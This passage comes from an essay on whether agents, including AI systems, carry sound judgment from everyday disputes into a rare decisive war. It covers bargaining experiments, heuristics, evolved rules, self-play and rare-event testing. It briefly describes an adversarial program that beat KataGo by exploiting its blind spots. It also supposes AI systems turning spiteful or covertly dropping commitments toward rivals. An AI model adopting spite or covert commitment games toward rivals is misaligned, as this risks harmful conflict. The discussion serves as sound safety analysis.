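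Learning transfers less reliably between games that differ more, even if their logic is the same. In *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games* (2004 draft, published in 2008), Cooper and Kagel studied games in which one player knows something that the other has to infer from the first player's action. For example, a shop might keep its prices low to convince a possible competitor that its costs are low. In one experiment, Cooper and Kagel changed only the scale and presentation of the payoffs. Transfer was considerable but incomplete, because learning stalled after the change.

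In other experiments, Cooper and Kagel (2007) changed what a good player should do from one game to the next. In the first game, strong and weak players could settle into a stable pattern of acting alike. In the second, the only stable pattern without randomizing was for strong players to do something that weak ones would not imitate. Experience with the first game helped individuals in the second if the instructions described a meaningful setting, but hindered them if the instructions were abstract. What carried over depended on whether people recognized that the new game was related to the old one, and the parties to an unprecedented war might not recognize how it resembles earlier conflicts.

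The most encouraging results come from the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. With illustrative payoffs, each gets 100 if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter gets 60 whatever the other does. Both do best if they both hunt stag, but hare is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is less than 60 percent likely to hunt stag. Economists used to expect people who played one such game repeatedly to settle on hare, the safer choice.

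Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) instead had participants play 75 similar stag hunts in groups of eight. They varied the payoffs and moved the outcomes around, so that nobody could succeed by always choosing the top row. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, report that whenever a group settled on a convention, it was the one best for everyone, a surprising result that they also replicated. The variety seems to have led people to a general principle, as the reply would predict.

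David Cooper and John Van Huyck bet five dollars on how far this principle would carry. Two groups of eight played the stag hunts and then a game in which each person picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone does best if all pick 7, but one low number spoils the result for the whole group. Both groups had learned to cooperate in the stag hunts, but in the new game they quickly fell to the safe, low numbers. Cooper attributes this to how many people each player depends on. If each person is 80 percent likely to cooperate, a stag hunter with one partner faces a 20 percent risk of disappointment, while someone who depends on seven others faces a 79 percent risk, because 0.8^7 is 0.21. People may have carried the principle over but found it was no longer good enough.

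The two economists then designed a more forgiving test. After the 75 stag hunts, groups played 14 games in which each player did best by matching the lowest, second-lowest or some higher-ranked number picked by the other seven players. The rank to match changed at random. Although these games looked quite unlike stag hunts, people with stag hunt experience picked higher numbers than people without it, especially in groups that had learned to hunt stag together. How someone had played the first stag hunts predicted little about their later choices, which suggests that those choices reflected learning and not just personality.

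So people can apply a principle learned in one game to a dissimilar one. But both kinds of game reward coordination, and neither involves a threat of ruin. The participants were also adults with a lifetime of experience dealing with other people, so their success may be weak evidence of what an AI system would learn from 75 games.

Other experiments that Cooper and Van Huyck review had mixed results. In one, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) moved people between versions of a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess. Experienced players at first did no better in the new version than beginners, but they then learned faster. Faster learning is a form of transfer, but it doesn't help an agent that plays only once.

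Experience can also carry over too readily. When the rules changed from round to round, Cooper and Van Huyck's participants treated earlier rounds as more relevant than they were, and earned less than groups whose rules stayed the same.

### The price of being consistent everywhere

An agent may have a general ability but not use it in every situation. For example, most people who can do long division still guess at a restaurant tip. Bales argues that AI systems may likewise have good reason not to be perfectly consistent, because the downsides of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

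His first point about the benefits is that an agent loses nothing through a flaw that no one exploits. Suppose an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral. To profit from this, somebody would have to know about the preferences, want to exploit them and own some of the mineral. Besides, people who want to exploit others usually use force, lies or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. The same is true in a war, where a perfectly consistent agent can still fall for a feint.

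An agent that spends effort on consistency has less left for other improvements, such as learning more about finance. Consistency also takes a lot of calculation. An agent that distinguishes 30 yes-or-no facts about the world has more than a billion possible states to consider. It can use a coarser description or an approximation, but then it loses detail or accuracy.

Bales finds some support in institutions that survive fierce competition. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. If they vote on each pair as a company board, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, a cycle that someone could exploit. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because this does little harm or the benefits outweigh the harm. Bales calls this evidence merely suggestive.

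For these reasons, he suggests that AI systems may maximize expected utility mainly in the situations they are most likely to meet. With current methods, those would be situations similar to training, so they would not include a decisive conflict unless developers managed to include something like it in training. He also allows that systems may only approximate expected utility maximization, or may do so only where exploitation is a serious risk.

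Bales's weighing of benefits and drawbacks fits blind selection better than it fits an agent with foresight. An agent that thinks ahead can multiply even a small probability of war by the enormous loss, and may conclude that consistency is especially worthwhile in that case. The habit of thinking longer when more is at stake is also useful in ordinary life, where stakes range from a few cents to a whole company. Selection could favor that habit in frequent situations, and it would then help in a rare one, provided the agent recognized the danger and had time to think.

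### Repairing flaws before the conflict

If Omohundro is right that advanced systems will look for their own flaws and repair them, they might not need to inherit good judgment about war. For example, the system with the rule "never take less than half" could imagine turning down 40 to fight for an expected 20, notice that it prefers the 40, and drop the rule.

Bales says in a footnote that he is unsure whether to expect such self-modification, and he describes a case in which a repair looks bad to the system that would have to make it. Suppose a system prefers site A to site B, B to C, and C to A. It can design a successor with consistent preferences only by dropping one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to move from C to A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its own standards its successor would be paying for a worse site. The original might still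 accept this to avoid cycling among the three sites.

Dropping "never take less than half" seems easier, since the system already prefers 40 to 20, but the rule may be getting it better offers. If rivals learn that it will accept 40 in a decisive conflict, they have less reason to offer 50. The system might therefore keep the rule on purpose, or drop it secretly and hope that no rival tests it. Keeping the rule could even be rational if rivals can see the commitment and are likely to give way. But two systems with such commitments could then clash, and better reasoning by either side does not rule this out.

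Repairs also take time. Clifton notes that if building a successor better suited to cooperation is slow and difficult, a system that tries may fall behind its rivals at a critical moment. And a system has to look for its flaws with the judgment it already has. If it overrates its chances in wars, it will probably overrate them in the wars it imagines. Checking its forecasts of everyday events would help only if its overconfidence extends beyond wars.

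### When toughness or spite carries over

Bargaining offers one way that success in everyday disputes could go with bad judgment about war, so a covariance of −0.3 may be less contrived than it seems. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) modifies a standard bargaining model by letting agents' attitudes to conflict differ from its effect on their fitness. Agents with higher fitness reproduce more. "Irrationally" tough agents get better bargains but fight more wasteful conflicts. The attitudes that evolve resemble biases psychologists have found in people and inevitably lead to some conflict.

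A simpler example with made-up numbers shows how toughness can spread even though it harms everyone. Two agents dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight and loses 20 by fighting, so a fight is worth 30 to each on average. Soft agents accept any share of at least 30, while tough agents insist on at least 60. Each agent can see the other's minimum. If the two minimums add up to 100 or less, each agent gets its minimum and they split the rest equally; otherwise they fight.

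- Two soft agents get 50 each.
- A tough agent gets 65 from a soft one, who gets 35.
- Two tough agents fight, and each gets 30 on average.

A single tough agent among soft ones gets 65 when everybody else gets 50, so toughness spreads until three quarters of the agents are tough. At that point, 56 percent of disputes end in a fight, and both types average 38.75, less than the 50 they would all get if everyone were soft.

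Everyday disputes don't show what these agents would do in a decisive conflict. Some tough agents may overvalue any fight by 30, while others may insist on 60 no matter what. As long as a fight is really worth 30, both kinds demand 60, so selection can't favor one over the other. Suppose that a far more destructive war costs each side 45, so that fighting is worth only 5. Two agents of the first kind would demand 35 each and settle. Two of the second kind would still demand 60 each, so they would fight and get 5 each when they could have had 50 each.

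Agents of the second kind are irrational if they would rather have 50 than 5 but follow their rule anyway. If they hate accepting less than 60 more than they hate war, they are rational in the sense used here, and selection has made their preferences dangerous. Clifton calls an extreme version of this attitude unforgivingness. Such an agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept a settlement it doesn't want. Reflection wouldn't change this preference, because it isn't a mistake by the agent's own standards.

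Clifton warned that spite could spread when training rewards relative scores. Whether it does depends on the number of rivals. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. With two rivals, their average falls by 1.5, so the agent gains 0.5 points relative to them. With ten rivals, their average falls by only 0.3, so the agent loses 0.7 points relative to them. This kind of spite therefore improves an agent's relative score in small groups, and the leading AI systems may well form a small group. Evolutionary game theorists have also studied how selection can favor aggression toward outsiders, and Clifton suggests that AI training could create similar pressures.

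Spite can lead to war even if neither agent wants war for its own sake. The rival's losses partly compensate a spiteful agent for its own, so it accepts fewer settlements. If both agents in the dispute over 100 subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, and fighting has its original cost of 20 each, then each wants a share of at least 43, instead of the 30 it would accept without spite. The range of peaceful divisions shrinks from 40 points to about 13, and a small misjudgment is enough to start a fight. If each agent believes that it has a 60 percent chance of winning, two agents without spite can still settle because each needs only 40, but two spiteful agents go to war because each needs more than 53.

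## Ecological rationality: decision rules fitted to their environment

When a heart attack patient arrives at a hospital, a doctor has to decide quickly whether the patient is at high or low risk. Staff at one medical center in San Diego record as many as 19 measurements, but the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues found a way to classify patients with at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older patient's risk depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. Gigerenzer and Todd report in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, the opening chapter of a 1999 book, that this method is more accurate than some complex statistical ones.

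Gigerenzer and Todd call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, ecologically rational to the degree that it is "adapted to the structure of an environment," so no rule is good or bad in itself. If successful agents mostly rely on such rules, their success in ordinary disputes shows only that the rules suit ordinary disputes, which is close to P3. But Gigerenzer and Todd also claim that simple rules work well in new situations, which would count against P3.

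### Two standards of rationality

So far, "rational" has meant maximizing expected utility given one's beliefs. Ecological rationality is a separate standard. Gigerenzer and Todd distinguish coherence, which is consistency among an agent's own judgments, from correspondence, which is success in the outside world. Someone who thinks Elvis is 90 percent likely to be alive and 10 percent likely to be dead is coherent, but he may waste many nights waiting for Elvis to appear. Conversely, one of their heuristics can produce circular judgments, like the traveler's preferences in Omohundro's example, and still yield fairly accurate guesses in some environments.

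This is different from the claim that people are irrational. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used heuristics to explain why people's judgments depart from the laws of probability. Gigerenzer and Todd think those laws are often the wrong test. A doctor who ignores 16 measurements breaks the rule to use all the available evidence, but her patients are better off if this helps her classify them more accurately.

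In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), the economist Vernon Smith applies the term "ecological rationality" to markets and other institutions. He contrasts it with constructivist rationality, the deliberate use of reason to design a rule or plan. In his early experiments, small groups of buyers and sellers arrived at prices close to those economic theory predicts, though nobody had calculated them. The traders reached these prices over several rounds of trading, and the parties to a decisive conflict would not have repeated rounds.

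The heart attack method also depended on repetition. Each decision may lead to a patient's death, but hospitals see so many heart attacks that researchers could check the three questions against earlier patients' records.

### A rule that wins 99 disputes and loses the hundredth

Suppose two agents each receive a final offer for a share of a prize worth 100. An agent that refuses has to fight, with an even chance of winning the prize. In ordinary disputes a fight costs the agent 10, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40. One agent follows a fixed rule, "accept 40 or more, otherwise fight." The other makes a new estimate of the value of fighting for each offer. Its estimates are right on average, but each is either 20 too high or 20 too low, with equal probability.

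The second agent wrongly refuses offers between 40 and 60 when its estimate is 60, and wrongly accepts offers between 20 and 40 when its estimate is 20. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it makes a mistake in one dispute out of five and loses an average of 10 points per mistake. It therefore does 2 points worse per dispute than the first agent, or 198 points worse over 99 disputes.

In the hundredth dispute, a fight would take away 500 points, so fighting is worth −450, and the offer is 30. The first agent refuses the offer, as always, and ends up 480 points worse off on average than if it had accepted. The second agent estimates that fighting is worth −430 or −470, so it accepts. Over all 100 disputes the second agent scores 282 points more than the first, but any process that selected between the two before the hundredth dispute would have kept the first.

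Statisticians explain such reversals by dividing the error of an estimate into parts. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this division to explain why heuristics succeed:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average, and noise is variation nobody could have predicted. A fixed rule has no variance, because it gives the same answer whatever the data. The table shows bias² plus variance for four ways of estimating the value of a fight.

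| Method | Ordinary dispute | Hundredth dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume 40 | 0 | 240,100 |
| Always assume 50 | 100 | 250,000 |
| Make one estimate | 400 | 400 |
| Average 16 independent estimates | 25 | 25 |

Always assuming 50 gives the wrong answer every time, but in ordinary disputes its expected error is smaller than that of a single unbiased estimate. Averaging 16 such estimates removes this advantage. Simple rules therefore do best when information is scarce or unreliable and the environment is close to their assumptions.

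A method that takes in too much detail can mistake chance variation for a pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. Gigerenzer and Todd imagine a man who records the weather every day for a year and dresses by his notes the next year. He wears shorts on April 15 because it was hot last April 15, and gets cold and wet. He would do better using weekly averages. They also argue that the most informative signs tend to stay informative, so a rule that relies on a few of them can still work when the environment changes. For example, April is rainy in northern places year after year.

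The fixed rule in the example ignores how much an agent could lose in a fight. This does no harm in the first 99 disputes, where the potential loss is always the same, but in the hundredth it is the most important fact. A simple rule helps an agent avoid overfitting, but it doesn't protect the agent when something it has learned to ignore changes.

A rule can fail occasionally and still be the best overall. If a fight in the hundredth dispute had meant losing 200 points instead of 500, the first agent would have been 180 points worse off for refusing the offer and would still be 18 points ahead. But an agent benefits from its earlier gains only if it survives the exceptional case, and the loser of a decisive conflict might not survive.

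### Rules that evolved for the usual case

In *Rule Rationality*, Aumann (2017) distinguishes act rationality from rule rationality, an idea he set out in a 2008 discussion paper. An act-rational agent chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational agent follows the rule that does best overall in a given kind of situation, even if it occasionally leads to a bad choice. Aumann thinks Kahneman and Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, were both right, because Smith studied the usual case and Kahneman studied the exceptions.

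In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann described an experiment by the entomologist Andreas Bertsch. For the first weeks of some bees' lives, Bertsch put nectar only in blue artificial flowers, then switched it to yellow ones. The bees kept visiting the empty blue flowers until they starved. Aumann's explanation is that bees can learn which flowers have nectar only when they are young. This is enough in a meadow, where flowers that give nectar one week usually still give it the next. As he put it, "Evolution is not going to work on things that don't occur in nature." His claim is close to P1, but he notes in his slides that the experiment was never published, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

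Aumann's second example is the ultimatum game. Even when two strangers play it once, anonymously, for 100 marks, people usually turn down an offer of 20 and get nothing. Aumann traces this to pride and a desire for revenge, which he says evolved because someone who accepts bad offers in ordinary life gets a reputation for it. The rule "never take less than half" also protects a reputation that isn't at stake in a single anonymous game.

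Such a rule can be fatal. Eating when hungry normally keeps people alive, but Aumann mentions that some concentration camp survivors died after the Second World War because they ate too much.

Aumann recommends rule rationality only when thinking about each case would be too much trouble. He fastens his seat belt even to drive around the block, because deciding whether the trip is long enough to need it would take longer than the trip. But he would advise a student in the ultimatum game to take the 20 marks. He repeated the general argument in *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) and in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*, a 2025 lecture.

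*Naturalized Rationality, Evolutionary Psychology and Economic Theory* (2013) objects that evolutionary explanations have a limited scope, and that rule rationality amounts to a call for them where they are possible. Mistakes are also hard to recognize. A student who rejects 20 marks may be following a rule that no longer suits him, or he may prefer punishing a stingy stranger to having the money. His choice looks the same in both cases, but it is irrational in the expected utility sense only in the first.

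In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) give a more general reason why evolved rules can fail. Rules that do equally well where they evolved may perform differently in a new environment, some of them very badly. Selection could not have favoured one of these rules over another, just as it cannot during peacetime if the rules differ only in war.

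Their example is the matching law, which describes animals that divide their time between food sources in proportion to the food they have got from each. Matching works badly in the following case, which uses invented numbers. One dispenser refills about once a minute and keeps its food until the bird comes. A second gives two rewards for each minute of pecking. A bird that makes frequent short visits to the first dispenser can collect almost everything there and still spend 90 percent of its time at the second, for nearly 2.8 rewards a minute. A matching bird divides its time equally and gets about 2. If both dispensers refilled like the first, the bird would lose very little by matching.

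Houston and colleagues also warn that researchers may be wrong about what is optimal, because their experiments leave out something that matters in nature. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues give several examples in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. In one, birds, insects and fish often prefer the food source they discovered when hungry, even if another is equally good or better. Simulations suggest that this bias can evolve where conditions change slowly between rich and poor, because hunger is a sign of poor conditions, in which choosing well matters most.

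Even circular preferences can be explained this way. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argue in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal with a good overall strategy may violate the usual axioms of rational choice. In nature, the food a bird sees now often indicates what it will find next, so the presence of a third food can reasonably change its choice between the other two. An experimenter who offers each pair separately may then record circular preferences. Selection doesn't remove an inconsistency that appears only in a laboratory, because it doesn't reduce fitness.

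Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are easy to invent after the fact, and they want models that predict which species should have a bias and how strong it should be. For example, some animals respond differently to the same reward depending on whether they were used to better or worse ones. Researchers have found this in honeybees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. A good model should account for this difference between species.

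Evolution in changing environments can also favor general caution. Fawcett and colleagues describe models in which animals evolve to act as if conditions were worse than they are, because bad generations have the greatest effect on long-term fitness. A cautious agent might do better in a decisive conflict, if caution there means settling. However, selection in these models favors optimism when conditions differ between places and last for many generations.

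### Learning about rare events from experience

People who learn the odds of a risk from experience often give rare outcomes less weight than people who read the same odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), divided 100 students into two groups. One group read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn from the gamble behind that button. These students could sample as long as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

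In one problem, the students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble attracted 36 percent of those who read the odds and 72 percent of those who learned by clicking. The groups' choices differed in the expected direction in all six problems.

Much of the difference came from small samples. The median student clicked only 15 times, or about seven per button. In seven draws, an outcome with a 10 percent chance fails to appear 48 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent chance fails to appear 93 percent of the time. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains the whole effect. A student who has never seen the loss of 32 ignores it because she has no reason to think it exists, not because she underweights it.

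Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. The largest body of evidence is the meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In these data, small samples were the largest cause of the gap between decisions from description and decisions from experience, but a gap remained when sampling error had almost disappeared. Its size also depended on the kind of problem, and the signs that people weighted probabilities differently came from problems with one safe and one risky option.

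An agent that learns about conflict only by taking part in small disputes is like the students who clicked, except that no number of small disputes would show it a decisive conflict. It might therefore act as if the worst outcome could not happen, much as bankers do after a long calm. But an agent can also learn about war from descriptions. People who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it too much weight, so an agent that learns this way might be too cautious. The experiments can't show which kind of learning would dominate in a decisive conflict. They also involved small sums of money, and nobody had to predict an opponent's move.

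### Habits in one-shot games

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether people carry habits from repeated games into games they play once. Participants first spent about 20 minutes playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one version, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. In the other, the chance was 1 in 8, so most games ended after one round.

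Clifton's payoffs (−1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, 0 for defecting alone) show why agents learn different habits in the long and short games. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then always defects. In the long games, you average −8 if you always cooperate and −14 if you always defect. In the short games, those averages are −1.1 and −0.3.

All the participants then played the same one-shot games. Those who had come from the long games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness, even though this could not benefit them later. The effect was strongest among people who tended to rely on intuition. This fits rule rationality well, since people seem to have learned a rule for dealing with others and kept following it after the reason for it had gone.

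Some participants may instead have formed a sensible belief, rather than a habit, by learning that the other people in the room were cooperative. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the later games people only chose how much money to give a stranger. The habits were also at most an hour old and came from one kind of game. Still, the experiment shows that the direction of the error depends on an agent's history. Habits from the long games made people kinder than self-interest required, and such kindness would help prevent a war.

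When stakes are small, people may follow a habit because thinking isn't worth the effort. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied much larger stakes on the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, they got nothing. Stealing therefore never paid less than splitting, whatever the other contestant chose.

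Of the 574 contestants, 53 percent chose to split. They were more willing to split when the jackpot was small for the show, even if it was large by everyday standards. The researchers call this the "big peanuts" effect. Contestants seem to have judged the stakes by comparison with other sums they had seen on the show. An agent that judges a conflict by comparison with its earlier conflicts might similarly misjudge how much it could lose.

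The show is a poor test of whether people's habits misled them. Contestants may have cared about their partners, and they knew that friends, employers and millions of strangers would be watching. Although the choice was one-shot within the game, it could affect their reputations afterwards.

### Simple rules in unfamiliar games

Some rules that use very little information do well in many different games. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig (2020) used computer simulations to compare simple and complex rules in a wide range of one-shot games, varying features such as the number of actions and how many payoffs were unknown. One of the more robust rules was to choose the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent were choosing at random. It doesn't require any information about the opponent's payoffs.

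In the game of Chicken described earlier, yielding gives an agent 50 or 20, depending on what its opponent does, and holding firm gives it 80 or −100. The averages are 35 and −10, so an agent that follows the averaging rule yields. If both agents follow the rule, they get 50 each. The two systems that reasoned carefully from wrong beliefs about each other both held firm and got −100 each. A crude rule that doesn't predict the opponent's choice can therefore do better than maximizing expected utility with bad predictions.

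If a clash gives each side 0 instead of −100, the average for holding firm rises to 40, so two agents that use the rule both hold firm and get 0. The rule avoids war in the first version because the agent knows how bad a clash would be. It would be less reliable in a conflict with new weapons, where an agent could easily enter 0 for a clash when the true payoff was −1,000.

An opponent can also exploit the rule, because other agents, unlike the weather, can change their behavior in response to it. If an opponent knows that an agent will yield in Chicken, it can hold firm and take 80, leaving the agent with 20. Gigerenzer and Todd treat other agents as the most important part of an agent's environment, and note that being unpredictable can help in competition, as when a hare zigzags to escape a fox.

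### Learning when to think

People don't follow one rule everywhere. They learn which rule suits which problem, and sometimes they stop and calculate. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, describe the mind as making the best use of limited time and computing power. In simplified form, an agent should use the decision procedure *h* with the highest value of

E[U(h)] − cost(h)

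The first term is the expected utility of the choice the procedure leads to, and the second is what the agent gives up by using the procedure.

The agents in the 100 disputes show how this could work. An agent that estimates the value of a fight scores 2 points less than one that follows the fixed rule in an ordinary dispute, but 480 points more in the exceptional one. Estimating is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the present dispute is exceptional is above 2/482, or about 1 in 240. An agent that knows how much is at stake can have good reason to drop its usual rule even when the dispute is probably ordinary. The first agent failed because it never considered that a dispute might be exceptional.

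In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to use features of a problem, such as its size or the time available, to predict how well each strategy will work. This lets them choose a strategy for a new problem, as long as its features have reliably predicted which strategies work in the past. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that an agent that can imagine only a few outcomes should give extra attention to extreme ones, because overlooking those would harm its decisions most. Such an agent would be less likely to overlook the possibility of war just because it had never been in one.

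Gigerenzer and Todd criticize an older version of this approach, in which a person calculates when to stop gathering information. That calculation may require more knowledge than the original decision, and deciding how long to spend on it would take another calculation. Lieder and Griffiths can avoid this regress if evolution or learning has already made the trade-off. But then the agent's choice of procedure depends on past environments as much as a rule of thumb does.

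People sometimes drop a costly habit when enough is at stake. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011) describes ultimatum games played in villages in northeast India for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work. People often rejected low offers when the sum was small, but rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that an agent would refuse 40 and fight for an expected 20. However, the villagers could see exactly how much money they would lose by refusing, and they knew how useful it was.

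People don't always calculate when the stakes are high. Gigerenzer and Todd tell of a philosopher struggling to decide whether to leave Columbia University for a rival. A colleague advised him to maximize his expected utility, since he was always writing about it. The philosopher replied, "Come on, this is serious." He may have been right to reject the advice, because a calculation is only as good as the probabilities and utilities that go into it.

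Some decision methods combine quick judgment with foresight. According to Gigerenzer and Todd, fire commanders usually think of one plan, imagine how it would go, and carry it out if it seems good enough. If not, they consider another. This lets them reject a bad plan without suffering its results, but they need their experience of many fires to predict those results reliably.

### A conflict with no past environment

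On this view, an agent in a decisive conflict will respond to whatever resemblance it notices to familiar situations. An agent used to haggling may treat the conflict as haggling on a larger scale, and one trained on repeated games may treat it as the start of a long relationship. If we know the agent's rule and how the conflict differs from the situations where the rule worked, we can often predict the direction of its mistake. A rule that depends on reputation will lead the agent to refuse too many offers, and a rule that ignores the damage from fighting will fail worst when that damage is greatest.

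Without those details, we can predict very little from this view. We can't tell which resemblance the agent will notice, or which of several equally successful peacetime rules it has. We also can't conclude that the agent will do badly, since a rule may fit a new environment by luck.

Evidence that simple rules are robust doesn't remove this uncertainty. Researchers show that a rule is robust by testing it in many environments, which they must choose themselves. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig were able to do this because they could write down thousands of games and calculate who won. Doing the same for a decisive conflict would require knowing what the parties could do, what each outcome would be worth to them, and which rules their rivals would follow.

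## Whether AI training can supply the missing experience

AI developers can train a system for war before one happens by simulating one a million times and reinforcing whatever leads to good results. If the simulation is close enough to the real thing, the system encounters decisive conflicts often in training. P2, the premise that such conflicts are too rare to sort agents beforehand, would then be false.

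A simulator can make an AI system act in a simulated war, score the result and change the system thousands of times a day, far more often than the models from population genetics require. Birds can't rehearse a flood that has never come, and a bank's stress test only calculates its losses in a crisis. However, the AI system learns about the simulated war, so it will do well in a real one only to the extent that the two are alike.

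### Practice against copies

In self-play, a system practices against copies of itself. It starts by making nearly random moves. After each batch of games, a training algorithm makes moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. The improved system then plays against copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does.

The chess program AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, started with only the rules and learned from 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

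Copies of an AI system can also pool what they learn. Suppose a trap comes up in one game out of 10,000. A player who plays 100 games a day meets it about once in 100 days. If 10,000 copies each play 100 games a day, together they meet it about 100 times a day, and they all learn to avoid it from a single update. This differs from selection among finished models, where all the copies count as one candidate.

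But a longer record doesn't always help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often language models cooperated when shown different numbers of earlier rounds of a game. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25 percent when it saw 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both cases. The models only read the record and weren't retrained on it, but the result shows that agents can respond very differently to the same amount of experience.

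Self-play also prepares a system mainly for opponents that play as it does. The Go program KataGo learned largely through self-play and became stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program only to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders, although it did not play Go well. KataGo's developers could study those losses and train against them, but a system that first met such an opponent in a decisive conflict would have no chance to retrain after losing.

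Copies may also learn a convention that a rival trained elsewhere doesn't share, a danger Torges saw in separate training. Developers can reduce this risk by having each system practice with many different partners, just as people learned a more general principle from varied stag hunts than from a single one.

### Making rare events common

Rare events are as rare in an accurate simulator as they are in the real world. Importance sampling, a statistical method, makes them common in the simulator and then corrects the results for their increased frequency.

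Suppose one in 10,000 disputes is with a fanatic who will fight over anything, and an AI system causes a disaster in one in five of these disputes but in no others. Its true rate of disaster is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000 disputes. A tester who runs 10,000 realistic disputes has an 82 percent chance of seeing no disaster.

Now the tester makes half of the simulated opponents fanatics. In 10,000 disputes, the system meets about 5,000 of them and causes about 1,000 disasters. Since fanatics are 5,000 times more common in the simulator than in the world, each disaster gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is then

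1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

which is correct. Chance typically throws this estimate off by about 3 percent. To be as accurate with realistic disputes, the tester would need about 56 million of them.

In general, if p(x) is the probability of a situation *x* in the world and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, then

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The sum covers all *n* simulated situations, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in *x* and 0 if it doesn't.

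Developers can use the same weights in training, which keeps the average pressure on each habit the same as in the real world but with much less random noise. A habit that helps only against fanatics will still disappear if it loses more in ordinary disputes than it saves in the rare ones. If developers leave out the weights, they can teach the system to handle fanatics, however rare, but may also make it treat half of all strangers as fanatics.

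### A working case from driving tests

Engineers who test automated cars have to deal with rare disasters. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. At that rate, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is e^(−1.09m/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5 percent after 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

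Other engineers had already used importance sampling to test single maneuvers such as lane changes. Feng and colleagues extended the idea to long drives among many other cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Their method works as follows:

- Records of ordinary traffic show how often drivers brake, cut in or change lanes in each situation. These records supply p.
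- A learning program controls the cars around the one under test. It learns when a dangerous maneuver would reveal the most about the tested car, and makes such maneuvers more often than real drivers do. Its choices determine q.
- Since almost all driving is uneventful, the program discards the safe moments and learns only from the critical ones. The word "dense" in the title refers to this.
- The testers count crashes and weight each one by p/q.

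Feng and colleagues reported that this method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried it with a real automated car on test tracks, where a computer added virtual traffic to what the car detected.

The group later used dense learning to make cars safer as well as to test them. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses it for tests that adjust to each car, which helps because cars have different weaknesses. According to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), real critical events remain rare and expensive to collect, and dense learning can actively expose failures.

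### What a simulated war can leave out

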